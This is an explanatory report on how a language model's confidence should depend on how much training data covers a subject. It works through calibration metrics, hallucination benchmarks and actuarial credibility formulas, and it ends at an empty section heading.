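# How a language model's confidence should depend on how much data covers a subject

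## Confidence, calibration and subjects with little data

A large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, answers factual questions in the same fluent style whether the subject is famous or obscure. A model asked for Albert Einstein's birthday will almost certainly give 14 March, which appears in many of the documents it learned from. It will probably also give a day and month for someone whose date of birth appeared in those documents only once, in a local obituary. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

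In this report, confidence means the probability that a model gives, in whatever form, that its answer is right. For Einstein, it should be close to 100%. For a person whom the training text never mentions, a guessed date has about 1 chance in 365 of being right, so confidence should be around 0.3%. Confidence should fall somewhere between these for the person in the obituary and for most other subjects anyone could ask about, such as minor politicians, village churches and rare diseases that the training text mentions two or twenty times.

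### How a model learns facts

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model goes through an enormous body of text and, at every point, assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is near zero when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The probability of a longer phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. For example, the probability of "14 March" after "Einstein's birthday is" equals the probability of "14" times the probability of "March" after "Einstein's birthday is 14".

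A language model learns a fact as a tendency to continue certain sentences in certain ways, and each occurrence of the fact in the training text strengthens that tendency a little. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare knowledge, explains why a single occurrence has so little effect. A fact's average influence on the parameters is proportional to its share of the text, and later updates from more common material often overwrite that influence.

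Rarity matters less when a model can work a fact out from a rule. A model can spell a word that is rare in its training data because spelling follows rules, but no rule gives a person's birthday. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining also supplies only examples of fluent text, without labels marking statements as true or false. A model can therefore learn thoroughly that a sentence about a birthday ends in a date without learning which date.

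### The long tail, hallucination and abstention

The *long tail* is the large set of subjects and facts that each appear rarely in the training data. The name comes from the shape of a graph that ranks facts by how often web text repeats them. The curve starts high, with a few very common facts, then drops into a long, low stretch. In their survey, Badhe and colleagues report that the curve roughly follows a power law and that researchers have no single agreed definition of the tail. Some define it by counting mentions, while others start with whose languages, regions or histories the text leaves out. Counting is more useful here because an insurer's formula needs an amount of data, although Badhe and colleagues are probably right that low frequency alone doesn't capture everything that makes a subject hard for a model.

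A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement produced by a model, such as the three wrong birthdays. The alternative, when the model lacks the fact, is *abstention*: declining to answer. A factual question can therefore end in a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer, and a score that counts only right answers misses a great deal. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, assembled to be hard for the models of the time, records all three outcomes. OpenAI gives the results for two of its own models:

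| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

By accuracy the two are nearly level, with o4-mini slightly ahead. But o4-mini was wrong about three times as often.

Newer models know far more, but they still differ in how often they give a wrong answer when they don't know the right one. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and business, reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to get right. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model at the start of November 2026, with 68% of questions right, and had a net score of 46 on a scale that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. If that score is the percentage right minus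 the percentage wrong, as the scale suggests, Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly two thirds of those it didn't get right.

### Three ways to read a model's confidence

A sensible decision to abstain needs some measure of confidence behind it, and researchers obtain one in three main ways.

*Answer probability* is calculated from the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. Multiplying them would make long answers look doubtful just because they are long, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. Suppose an answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4. The product is 0.36, and the geometric mean is its square root, 0.6. Both numbers measure how strongly the model tends towards that particular wording, which need not equal the chance that the answer is true.

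*Agreement among repeated answers* needs no access to the model's internal numbers. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines it as the share of replies that give the most common answer when a model answers the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words. If the model gives three different birthdays in three attempts, agreement is one third, and more attempts would probably lower it. But a model can repeat the same mistake every time, and *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that consistency does not guarantee correctness.

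*Stated confidence* is the figure or phrase a model gives when someone asks how sure it is. It is the easiest of the three to obtain and the only one most users see, but it is coarse. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for probabilities about human lifespans. The six without a special reasoning mode gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their replies. A model that rounds this way can't give a figure between 0 and 5%, so it can't accurately state its confidence in a guess at a stranger's birthday, which should be about 0.3%.

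These readings can disagree about the same answer. Wei and colleagues asked models from 2024 each SimpleQA question 100 times and also asked them to state their confidence as a percentage. The stated percentages were consistently too high, but how often OpenAI's o1-preview repeated an answer roughly matched how often that answer was right. A single reading can also change with the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five small open models on four sets of questions, holding every answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The average answer probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer and asked for a confidence figure. The bare question made the models look underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, while the longer prompt made them look overconfident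 in all 20. Any claim that a model is overconfident on some subject therefore has to come with a description of how researchers measured its confidence.

### Calibration and how to measure it

*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) makes the usual comparison with a weather forecaster. She is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain, and her other forecasts match the outcomes in the same way. Likewise, 70% of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are right.

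Two scores put numbers on this. For *expected calibration error* (ECE), one sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − confidence|

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between an answer's confidence and its result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), averaged over all answers without grouping them. Lower is better for both scores.

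Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers 90% confidence, and four of those are right. It gives the other five 60% confidence, and two of those are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 20 percentage points, and each group holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. At 90% confidence, the squared error is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. At 60%, it is 0.16 for a right answer and 0.36 for a wrong one. The Brier score is the average squared error over all ten answers, (4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.225.

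If the model instead gives all ten answers 60% confidence, its confidence equals its accuracy, because six of the ten are right, and ECE falls to zero. The Brier score, however, rises to 0.24. The model has become perfectly calibrated by no longer distinguishing the answers it mostly gets right from the ones it mostly gets wrong. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) shows that the Brier score is the sum of a calibration error (the average *squared* gap, 0.025 in the original example) and the variation in right and wrong answers that remains among answers of equal confidence (0.20). The model with the better Brier score may therefore be the worse calibrated of two.

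*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares fifteen models, using the Brier score to measure calibration. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, with 82.7% right, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score of someone who picks at random among four options and states 25% confidence every time. These results are good evidence that knowing more and judging one's own answers well are separate abilities, but weaker evidence about calibration itself, because the Brier score also depends on how well a model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

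There is reason to expect pretraining to produce rough calibration, at least in the probabilities a model assigns to answers. If its high probabilities were all too high by the same factor, scaling them down would reduce the training penalty, so completed training should already have corrected them. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint in the 2025 paper, fit this account. They show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards some outputs over others. But the penalty is a total over the whole training text, so it can be near its minimum while the model's confidence about any particular rare subject is far off.

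### Good on average, overconfident on rare subjects

Expected calibration error (ECE) has the same limitation. For example, a model might answer 1,000 questions, 950 about common subjects and 50 about rare ones, with 90% confidence in every answer.

| Subjects | Questions | Right | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 950 | 880 | 92.6% | 90% |
| Rare | 50 | 20 | 40% | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 90% |

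Overall, confidence and accuracy agree exactly and ECE is zero, even though the model is overconfident by 50 points on rare subjects. Underconfidence of less than three points on common subjects cancels this out, because there are nineteen times as many of them. Measuring the two groups separately and then averaging by size doesn't help much either, since the result is 0.05, which most people would consider a good score. The overconfidence is clear only when the rare group's error is reported separately.

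*QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with two groups of answers of equal size. Confidence is 80% throughout and calibration is perfect overall, but one group is right 65% of the time and the other 95%, so the model is overconfident for someone who asks only about the first group's topics. Detommaso and colleagues describe a case closer to the long tail, in which a model could pass the ordinary test of calibration while being overconfident in its citations for theorems in functional analysis, a branch of mathematics, and underconfident about the capitals of US states.

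A model's confidence can change too little between easy and hard questions. In the lifespan test by Michael and colleagues, models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then estimated the chance that the guess was within a given margin. US life tables supplied the true chance. For a margin of one year, the models' average estimate was 34%, while the true chance was 10%. For a margin of twenty years, their estimate was 81% and the true chance was 92%. The test varied the difficulty of the question but didn't account for the amount of training text, so it doesn't settle how models behave on rare subjects. But the results are what one would expect if confidence stays near a general average while accuracy varies.

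### The insurer's version of the problem

Insurers have long had to decide how far to trust a general average. Suppose a company insures the ten employees of a bakery, who made two injury claims last year. Among all 100,000 workers the company covers, the rate is two claims per hundred workers a year. The bakery's own record suggests a rate ten times higher, but with so few people a single accident shifts that rate by ten points, and last year may have been bad luck. A premium based only on the bakery's record would change sharply from year to year. If the company charged everyone the general average instead, its premiums would add up correctly over the whole portfolio, but a dangerous workplace would pay the same as an office. Similarly, a model can attach 60% to every answer and have an ECE of zero, provided 60% of its answers are correct. In credibility theory, the branch of insurance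 mathematics that addresses this problem, the estimate is a weighted average of the two rates. The group's own rate gets weight Z = n/(n+k) and the general average gets the rest, where n is the amount of data the group has and k is a constant that sets how quickly Z rises as n grows.

An obscure person in the training text resembles the bakery, in that there is a little data on that person and a great deal on people in general. Models also answer more accurately about subjects with more mentions. But the comparison may mislead, because the insurer estimates a rate, while a model asked for a birthday gives a single answer that is either right or wrong. Also, twenty web pages that copy a date from each other are hardly twenty separate observations. This leaves open whether the insurer's formula for claim rates also gives a sound target for a model's confidence in a single fact about a subject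 that its training data barely covers.

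## The credibility formula: how insurers weigh a small sample against a wider average

American actuaries, the mathematicians who set insurance premiums, took up the bakery insurer's problem in the 1910s while pricing insurance against workplace injuries. They began with the simpler question of how much data a group needs before an insurer can ignore the wider average altogether.

### A threshold for full trust

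Mowbray, in *How Extensive a Payroll Exposure Is Necessary* (1914), studied the pure premium, the part of a premium that covers the expected cost of claims. He called it dependable if it had a high probability of being within a chosen distance of its true value. In his main example, he required a 90% chance of being within 10%. For temporary disability, which he assumed affected 5.5% of workers a year, the insurer needed a record of 4,605 workers. For fatal accidents, at 6 per 10,000 workers, it needed 448,264.

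These numbers of workers are far apart, but they correspond to nearly the same number of accidents, about 254 and 269. An insurer that counts claims instead of workers can therefore use roughly the same threshold for common and rare accidents. Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, show how to calculate it. If claims happen independently, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. With n expected claims, the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is √n. About 90% of outcomes fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so a 90% chance of being within 5% requires

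1.645 × √n = 0.05 × n, or n = (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims.

Actuaries commonly use this figure, although the 90% and the 5% are matters of judgment. A tolerance of 10% would lower the threshold to 271 claims, and one of 1% would raise it to about 27,000.

If a group has n claims, fewer than the threshold of 1,082, its own rate gets the weight Z = √(n/1,082), so 271 claims give a weight of one half. The square root comes from a limit on how much the premium may fluctuate. The variance of a group's observed rate is proportional to 1/n, and multiplying the rate by Z multiplies its variance by Z². For the result to fluctuate as much as a rate based on 1,082 claims, Z²/n must equal 1/1,082, which gives the formula.

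Actuaries call this rule *limited-fluctuation credibility*. It limits swings in premiums but does not account for how good an estimate the wider average is. The textbook chapter *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* points out that the derivation assumes the wider average has zero or negligible variance. The threshold also does not depend on how much groups differ from each other. A workplace with 1,082 claims would be priced on its own record alone even if every workplace had the same true rate, in which case the wider average would be the best estimate for all of them. If true rates differed fiftyfold, the wider average would be a very poor guide to any one workplace, but for a workplace with ten claims, its own record would still get a weight below 10%.

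### Whitney's balance

Whitney, in *The Theory of Experience Rating* (1918), had already included differences between groups in the calculation. His example is a machine shop whose insurer knows both the average rate for machine shops and this shop's own record. He argued that the right balance between the two depends on the size of the shop, how dangerous the work is, how much machine shops differ, and how reliable the average is. If all the shops were alike, an unusually bad record could only be bad luck, but the more they differ, the more likely it is that such a record reflects real danger.

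Whitney assumed that the true accident rates of the shops follow a normal curve. After some approximations, and taking the average for machine shops as known, he arrived at a weight that one can write as

Z = n / (n + P(1 − P)/σ²)

Here n is the number of workers in the shop, P is the average accident rate and σ² is the variance of the true rates among shops. Insurers could not measure σ² for every trade in 1918, so Whitney simplified the weight to Pn/(Pn + K), where Pn is the expected number of accidents in the shop and K is a constant that insurers had to set by judgment. *Credibility and Bonus-Malus*, another textbook chapter, credits Whitney with the square-root rule, but his paper contains this formula instead.

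Both kinds of weight were in use in the United States when the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann reviewed the subject for a conference in 1965. In *Experience Rating and Credibility*, published in 1967, he reported that the American formula did "an excellent job" and that many actuaries, starting with Arthur Bailey, had tried to prove it from general principles. Edouard Franckx later derived it by least squares, without assuming any particular distribution for an individual group's claims. Bühlmann added a short derivation that also makes no assumption about how the true rates are distributed across groups and uses only their averages and variances.

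### Deriving the formula

Take a portfolio of many groups of drivers, and let n be the number of driver-years in a group's record, where a driver-year is one driver insured for one year. The derivation uses five other quantities:

- r is the group's true claim rate, which the insurer doesn't know.
- x is the rate in the group's record, its claims divided by n.
- m is the wider average, the mean of r over all groups.
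- W is the within-group variance: how much the claims in a single driver-year vary around the group's true rate, averaged over groups.
- B is the between-group variance: how much the true rates r vary around m.

The insurer estimates r with a linear formula, a + bx, choosing the a and b that give the smallest expected squared error. This error is the average of (a + bx − r)² over all groups and all the records each group could have had by chance. The steps below follow Dean's appendix in *Topics in Credibility Theory* (2005).

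The first step splits the error into a part due to chance in the record and a part due to differences between groups:

a + bx − r = b(x − r) + [a − (1 − b)r]

Squaring this gives two squared terms and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero, because a group's record is as likely to err upwards as downwards in the sense that x − r has an average of zero for any given r. That leaves

expected squared error = b² × average of (x − r)² + average of [a − (1 − b)r]²

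The average of (x − r)² is W/n, since averaging n independent driver-years divides the variance by n. Only the last term contains a, and it is smallest when a equals the average of (1 − b)r, which is (1 − b)m. The estimate is therefore bx + (1 − b)m. Nothing in the set-up required the two weights to add up to one, but the best ones do. With this value of a, the last term becomes (1 − b)²B, so

expected squared error = b²W/n + (1 − b)²B

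A larger b lets in more of the chance variation in the record, and a smaller b lets in more of the error from treating the group as average. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives bW/n = (1 − b)B, and solving for b gives the credibility weight:

Z = B / (B + W/n) = n / (n + k), where k = W/B

The credibility constant k is W/B, where W is the average variance within groups and B is the variance between their true rates. Used alone, a group's own rate has an expected squared error of W/n after n observations, and the wider average has an expected squared error of B, so the two are equally good when n = k. Whitney's P(1 − P)/σ² is the same ratio, because P(1 − P) is the variance of an event with probability P.

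The error that remains follows from the same condition. Since ZW/n = (1 − Z)B, the term Z²W/n equals Z(1 − Z)B, and

remaining expected squared error = Z(1 − Z)B + (1 − Z)²B = (1 − Z)B

With no data, Z is 0 and the error is the full between-group variance. At n = k, the error is half that. The error also equals Z × W/n, where W/n is the error of the group's own rate. So with any amount of data, the weighted estimate is more accurate on average than either the wider average or the group's own rate.

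### A worked example

Suppose drivers across a portfolio make 0.10 claims per driver-year on average. The within-group variance is also 0.10, as it would be if claims followed a Poisson distribution, and the between-group variance is 0.0004. The groups' true rates therefore have a standard deviation of 0.02, so most lie between about 0.06 and 0.14. The credibility constant is 0.10/0.0004 = 250 driver-years.

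One group makes 10 claims in 50 driver-years, a rate of 0.20. This rate gets a weight of 50/(50 + 250) = 1/6, and the wider average of 0.10 gets the remaining 5/6, so the estimate is 1/6 × 0.20 + 5/6 × 0.10, or about 0.117. The table compares this group with larger groups that have the same observed rate. The typical error is the square root of the expected squared error, and for the wider average alone it is 0.020 for any group size.

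| Driver-years | Claims | Z | Estimate | Typical error, own rate alone | Typical error, weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.117 | 0.045 | 0.018 |
| 250 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.180 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

For the smallest group, most of the improvement over its own rate comes from using the wider average, and the group's ten claims add only a little. The square-root rule would give every group's own claims less weight, with 0.10 for 10 claims and 0.43 for 200, however much the true rates varied between groups. Under the credibility formula, if the between-group variance were 0.01 instead of 0.0004, k would fall to 10 driver-years and the smallest group's weight would rise to 0.83.

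### Groups of unequal size, and how to estimate k

Bühlmann's original model treats each year's result as one observation and assumes that the variance is the same every year. A firm with 40 vans one year and 10 the next doesn't fit that assumption, because its claim rate varies more in the year with 10 vans. Bühlmann and Erwin Straub's 1970 model instead assumes that the variance of a year's rate is inversely proportional to the amount insured, whether the insurer counts vans, workers or payroll. A group's rate is then its total claims divided by its total van-years, and n in the formula is that total number of van-years. The driver example already uses this version.

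In 1967 Bühlmann wrote that nobody had yet tackled the problem of estimating the two variances from data. Dean explains the method that actuaries now use. To estimate W, they calculate the variance of each group's results from year to year and average it over the groups. Observed rates differ partly by chance, so to estimate B, they take the variance of the groups' observed rates and subtract the part due to chance, which is W/n when all groups are the same size.

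One of Dean's examples has three years of records for each of 1,000 car policies. The average is 0.228 claims a year, and if claims follow a Poisson distribution, W is also 0.228. After the subtraction, B is about 0.02, so k is about 11.5 years and three years of records get a weight of 0.21. The estimate is then 0.18 claims a year for a policyholder with no claims and 0.53 for one with five claims, whose observed rate is 1.67 a year.

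When groups differ in size, the separate estimates may no longer add up to the right total. In another example, two carpentry contractors with 16 truck-years between them had 0.625 claims per truck-year, but their weighted estimates averaged 0.618. Dean corrects this by recalculating the wider average, weighting each contractor by its Z instead of its number of trucks.

### When the formula is the full Bayesian answer

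An insurer that knew the whole distribution of true rates, not just its mean and variance, could do better than a linear formula. It could use Bayes' theorem to work out how likely each possible true rate is, given the group's record, and then average the rates, weighting each by its probability. Bühlmann's formula is the closest linear approximation to this average.

Sometimes the two are identical. In the *gamma-Poisson* model, claims follow a Poisson distribution and the true rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve over positive numbers with two parameters, α and β. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* shows that the Bayesian estimate is then

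(α + number of claims) / (β + number of years)

and that k equals β. The driver portfolio fits this model with α = 25 and β = 250. The small group's estimate is (25 + 10)/(250 + 50) = 0.117, as before. In effect, the insurer starts every group off with 250 imaginary driver-years and 25 imaginary claims, then adds the real ones.

The *beta-binomial* model does the same for events that either happen or don't. If the unknown probability follows a beta distribution with parameters α and β, the estimate after s successes in n trials is (α + s)/(α + β + n), and k is α + β. With α = β = 1, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely in advance. In that case k is only 2, so one success in one trial moves the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3.

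In other cases, the two answers can be far apart. Mahler and Dean give an example with 100 dice, of which 60 have four sides, 30 have six and 10 have eight. Someone picks a die at random, rolls it, and asks for an estimate of its next roll. The average over all the dice is 3, the average variance within a die is 2.15 and the variance between the dice's averages is 0.45, so k is about 4.8 and a single roll gets a weight of 0.17. After a roll of 8, the formula gives 3 + 0.17 × 5, or about 3.9. But only an eight-sided die can roll an 8, so the estimate should be that die's average, 4.5. The formula misses this because it gives every roll the same weight, even one that identifies the die. This matters for facts, because one reliable page can be enough to establish someone's birthday.

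Bühlmann thought the Bayesian answer needed more justification than least squares. He preferred a reason that Paul Thyrion had suggested to him, that groups with the same record should together pay premiums that cover their claims. The Bayesian answer has this property, which is very close to calibration. If an insurer's Bayesian estimate is 0.12 for many groups, and its assumptions about the portfolio are right, the true rates of those groups average 0.12. The linear formula guarantees this only where it coincides with the Bayesian answer.

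### The James-Stein result

Statisticians derived nearly the same formula in a different way. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein considered a set of unknown means, each measured once with normally distributed error of the same known variance v. They proved that, with three or more means, pulling all the measurements towards a fixed point by a suitable amount gives a lower total expected squared error than leaving them unchanged, whatever the true means are. Such methods are called *shrinkage*.

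Bradley Efron and Carl Morris developed the connection with Bayesian estimation in the 1970s. When p measurements are pulled towards their own average x̄, each measurement xᵢ gets the weight

1 − (p − 3)v / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The credibility weight has the same structure. If v = W/n, then Z = B/(B + v) = 1 − v/(B + v). The measurements differ both because the true means differ and because of chance, so their variance, Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/(p − 1), estimates B + v. The James-Stein weight is therefore close to Bühlmann's Z with B + v estimated from the groups. The guarantee for this version requires at least four groups.

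Bühlmann's derivation treats the groups as random draws from a larger population. James and Stein needed no such assumption, which makes the case for shrinkage much stronger. But their guarantee covers only the total error over all the groups, and the estimate for any single group can be worse. In 1977, Efron and Morris applied shrinkage to the batting averages of 18 baseball players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season. It cut the total squared error in predicting the rest of the season to less than a third of the error from the unadjusted averages. Roberto Clemente, one of the best hitters of his time, started with an average of .400. His shrunken estimate was .294, and he hit .346 for the rest of the season.

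### Where the formula goes wrong

Clemente's case is typical of what happens to a group that really is unusual. The formula is the best linear one on average over the portfolio, and it achieves this partly at the expense of groups far from the mean. The driver portfolio can show the size of the effect. Its between-group variance of 0.0004 could come from a smooth spread of true rates, but it could also come from two kinds of group, with about 96% at a true rate of 0.096 and about 4% at 0.196. The mean, both variances and k would be unchanged. For groups with 50 driver-years, the typical errors would then be as follows:

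| True rate | Share of groups | Own rate alone | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.096 | 96% | 0.044 | 0.008 |
| 0.196 | 4% | 0.063 | 0.081 |

The formula makes estimates much more accurate for the ordinary groups but less accurate for the dangerous ones, because it pulls their estimates most of the way back to 0.10. More data reduces this error, but too slowly. A group with 200 claims in 1,000 driver-years almost certainly doesn't have a true rate of 0.096, which would produce only about 96 claims. The estimate should then be 0.196, but the formula gives 0.18. An insurer can't determine from two variances whether its portfolio has a smooth spread of rates or a few extreme groups.

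One remedy is to let the weights depend on more than the amount of data. *In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer* (Padayachy, Richman and colleagues, 2025) does this in a neural network for pricing motor insurance. For each policy, the network uses the claims of other policies, with learned weights that depend on how similar those policies are and how much data they have. The method improved predictions on a standard set of French motor policies, but it is less simple than a formula with one constant.

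Squared error can also be the wrong thing to minimise. In Dean's example, a line of insurance has rates from 0.10 to 100. An error of 2 is only 2% of the highest rate but 20 times the lowest, and the formula treats both errors alike. He suggests working with logarithms when relative errors matter more.

The formula can also give a large group's record too much weight, because it assumes that every additional driver-year or worker is an independent observation. Dean warns that a business paying 100,000 in premiums may not behave like ten independent businesses paying 10,000 each. Its results often vary more than the combined results of the ten would, and its record should then get less weight than n/(n + k).

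A portfolio with few groups gives a poor estimate of k. The subtraction used to estimate B can even give a negative number. In one of Dean's examples, one policyholder has 0, 3 and 0 claims in three years and another has 2, 1 and 2. The variance of their two averages is 0.22, but chance alone would produce 0.56 on average, so the estimate of B is −0.33. Actuaries then set B to zero, which makes Z zero and gives both policyholders the same premium. Charging them the same may be sensible, but six annual claim counts are weak evidence that the two are equally risky.

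The value of k can depend heavily on a modelling choice. For the two carpentry contractors, estimating W from the variation between years gives a k of 2.1 truck-years, while assuming that claims follow a Poisson distribution gives 4.4 from the same 16 truck-years of data. The higher k lowers the estimate for the contractor with the worse record, who had one claim per truck-year, from 0.91 to 0.86 claims per truck-year.

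As Dean notes, the formula is not strictly optimal when k is estimated. Moderate errors in k do little harm, however. Using a weight Z′ instead of the best weight Z raises the expected squared error by the fraction (Z′ − Z)²/(Z(1 − Z)). A k that is twice or half the right value therefore adds at most 12.5% to the error, whatever the size of the group, while a k that is wrong by a factor of ten can triple it. An insurer can therefore use a rough value of k, provided it has enough groups to get the order of magnitude right.

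## From a weighted average to confidence in a single fact

The credibility formula estimates a rate by averaging two others, which doesn't work for a fact like a birthplace. If one page gives Leeds as a painter's birthplace and most painters of her time came from London, a town between the two isn't a sensible estimate. A model can instead average probabilities, such as the probability that the answer is Leeds or the probability that its own answer is right. There are three reasonable ways to apply the formula to these probabilities, and they differ in what n counts.

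### Questions whose answer is a rate

The formula applies directly to questions about rates, such as how often a driver has accidents or how many patients get a headache from a drug. In an example from Mahler and Dean, the average driver has one accident every five years, and one driver has had three in the last five. The two rates are 0.20 and 0.60 accidents a year, and the best estimate for this driver is probably between them. If k is 10 years, the driver's own record gets a weight of 5/(5 + 10) = 1/3, and the estimate is 1/3 × 0.60 + 2/3 × 0.20 = 0.33 accidents a year.

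A model with data from only one small trial of a rare drug could do the same, pulling the trial's result towards the rate for similar drugs. But the driver's estimated rate of 0.33 doesn't include a measure of confidence. That requires the probability that the true rate falls within a given range, which we can calculate only from a full distribution of possible rates, not just a mean and two variances. If drivers' true rates follow a gamma distribution with this mean and this k, there is about a 68% chance that this driver's rate is between 0.2 and 0.5.

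### Questions with several candidate answers

Most questions about an obscure person have one right answer out of many candidates. Suppose a reader wants to know where the painter was born. Before reading anything about her, the reader gives each town a share m of the probability, and Leeds gets 0.05. The reader then finds n mentions of her birthplace. For each town, the group's own rate is the share of mentions that name it, and the wider average is m. The credibility formula gives

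probability of a town = (mentions of that town + k × m) / (n + k)

Statisticians derive this from a *Dirichlet distribution*, which extends the beta distribution from two outcomes to many. As in the beta-binomial model, k acts as a number of imaginary observations, here k imaginary mentions divided among the towns according to their shares. If all n real mentions name Leeds, then

confidence in Leeds = (n + km) / (n + k)

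| Mentions, all naming Leeds | Confidence with k = 2 | Confidence with k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |

A single mention is weak evidence if k is 2 and strong evidence if k is 0.1.

Researchers used this formula in language models long before the present kind existed. MacKay and Peto (1995), in *A hierarchical Dirichlet language model*, predicted each word from the word before it. Most pairs of words never occur in a given text, so the counts for a rare word say little about what usually follows it. The standard remedy was to mix these counts with the frequencies of words in the whole text, using weights that engineers tuned on separate blocks of text. MacKay and Peto instead assumed that the next-word probabilities for all preceding words come from one Dirichlet distribution. Bayes' theorem then gave them the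 mixture:

probability of next word = (times it followed this word + α × m) / (times this word occurred + α)

Their α is the same quantity as k. They describe it as roughly the number of observations needed to outweigh the prior, and in preliminary experiments its most probable value ranged from about 1.4 to 60.

They trained the model on about two million words of Canadian parliamentary debates and compared it with the standard method on new text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. On a sample of 243,000 words, the Dirichlet model scored 89.1 and the standard method scored between 88.5 and 89.6, depending on how many weights it used. The version with 150 separately tuned weights provides better evidence for the formula. Its weight on the wider average fell as the preceding word became more frequent,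 roughly as α/(n + α) predicts, although the tuning did not require this. Later models of the same family predicted better by also subtracting a discount from the counts, which gives the wider average more weight after words that have many different continuations.

MacKay and Peto also showed that a word's overall frequency is the wrong choice for m. They imagined a text full of the phrase "you see", in which the two words are equally common but "see" occurs only after "you". After a word the model hasn't seen before, "you" should be more likely than "see". The best m therefore depends on how many different words a word has followed, not on how often it occurs. Similarly, thousands of pages that mention Einstein's birth in Ulm should count as only one person born there, so they shouldn't make Ulm a likely birthplace for an unknown physicist.

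The formula gives the probability needed for word prediction, because many words can follow "you", but a painter has only one birthplace. Suppose seven pages give Leeds and three give Bradford, which also has a share of 0.05. With k = 2, the formula gives Leeds 59% and Bradford 26%, which are sensible probabilities for what an eleventh page will give, but not for where she was born. If each page independently had a 98% chance of being right, and a wrong page were equally likely to give any of 19 other towns, Leeds would be almost certain. That independence is hard to believe once three pages agree on the same supposed mistake. They may have copied it from each other, or two painters may have had the same name. Either way, the split among the sources isn't the probability of the fact, and is close to it only when nearly all the sources agree.

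### A model's own accuracy as the rate

The formula can also estimate how often a model is right in some domain, such as Estonian local history. This is closest to the insurer's problem, with the domain as the group and each graded answer as a driver-year. Suppose a model answers 60% of all questions correctly but has only one right answer out of five in this domain. With k = 10, those five answers get a weight of 5/15, so

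confidence = 1/3 × 0.20 + 2/3 × 0.60 = 0.47

The right k depends on how much accuracy varies between domains. If accuracy follows a beta distribution across domains, a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points corresponds to k = 10. With a standard deviation of 5 points, k would be about 95, and the same five answers would lower confidence only from 60% to 58%. A developer can estimate these variances the way an insurer does, and can grade more answers if five are too few.

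The formula suits this use because accuracy is a rate. But it gives every answer in the domain the same 47%, whether the answer concerns the history of Tallinn or of a hamlet. As *CALIBER* (2026) notes, a single average of this kind can pass a calibration test without showing which answers to doubt.

### High confidence with no data

With no data on the subject, Z is zero and the estimate is the wider average, m. An insurer charges a new customer the average premium for the class, not a premium of zero. Likewise, a model's confidence about an unknown subject should equal m, which may be high or low.

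Suppose the training text never mentions a certain species of beetle. A model should still be almost certain that the adults have six legs, because nearly all adult insects do. But if asked what year a biologist first described the species, it should be only around 1% confident in any one year. A rule that made the model unsure whenever it had no data on a species would work for the year, but would make it far too unsure about the legs.

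### When one mention is enough

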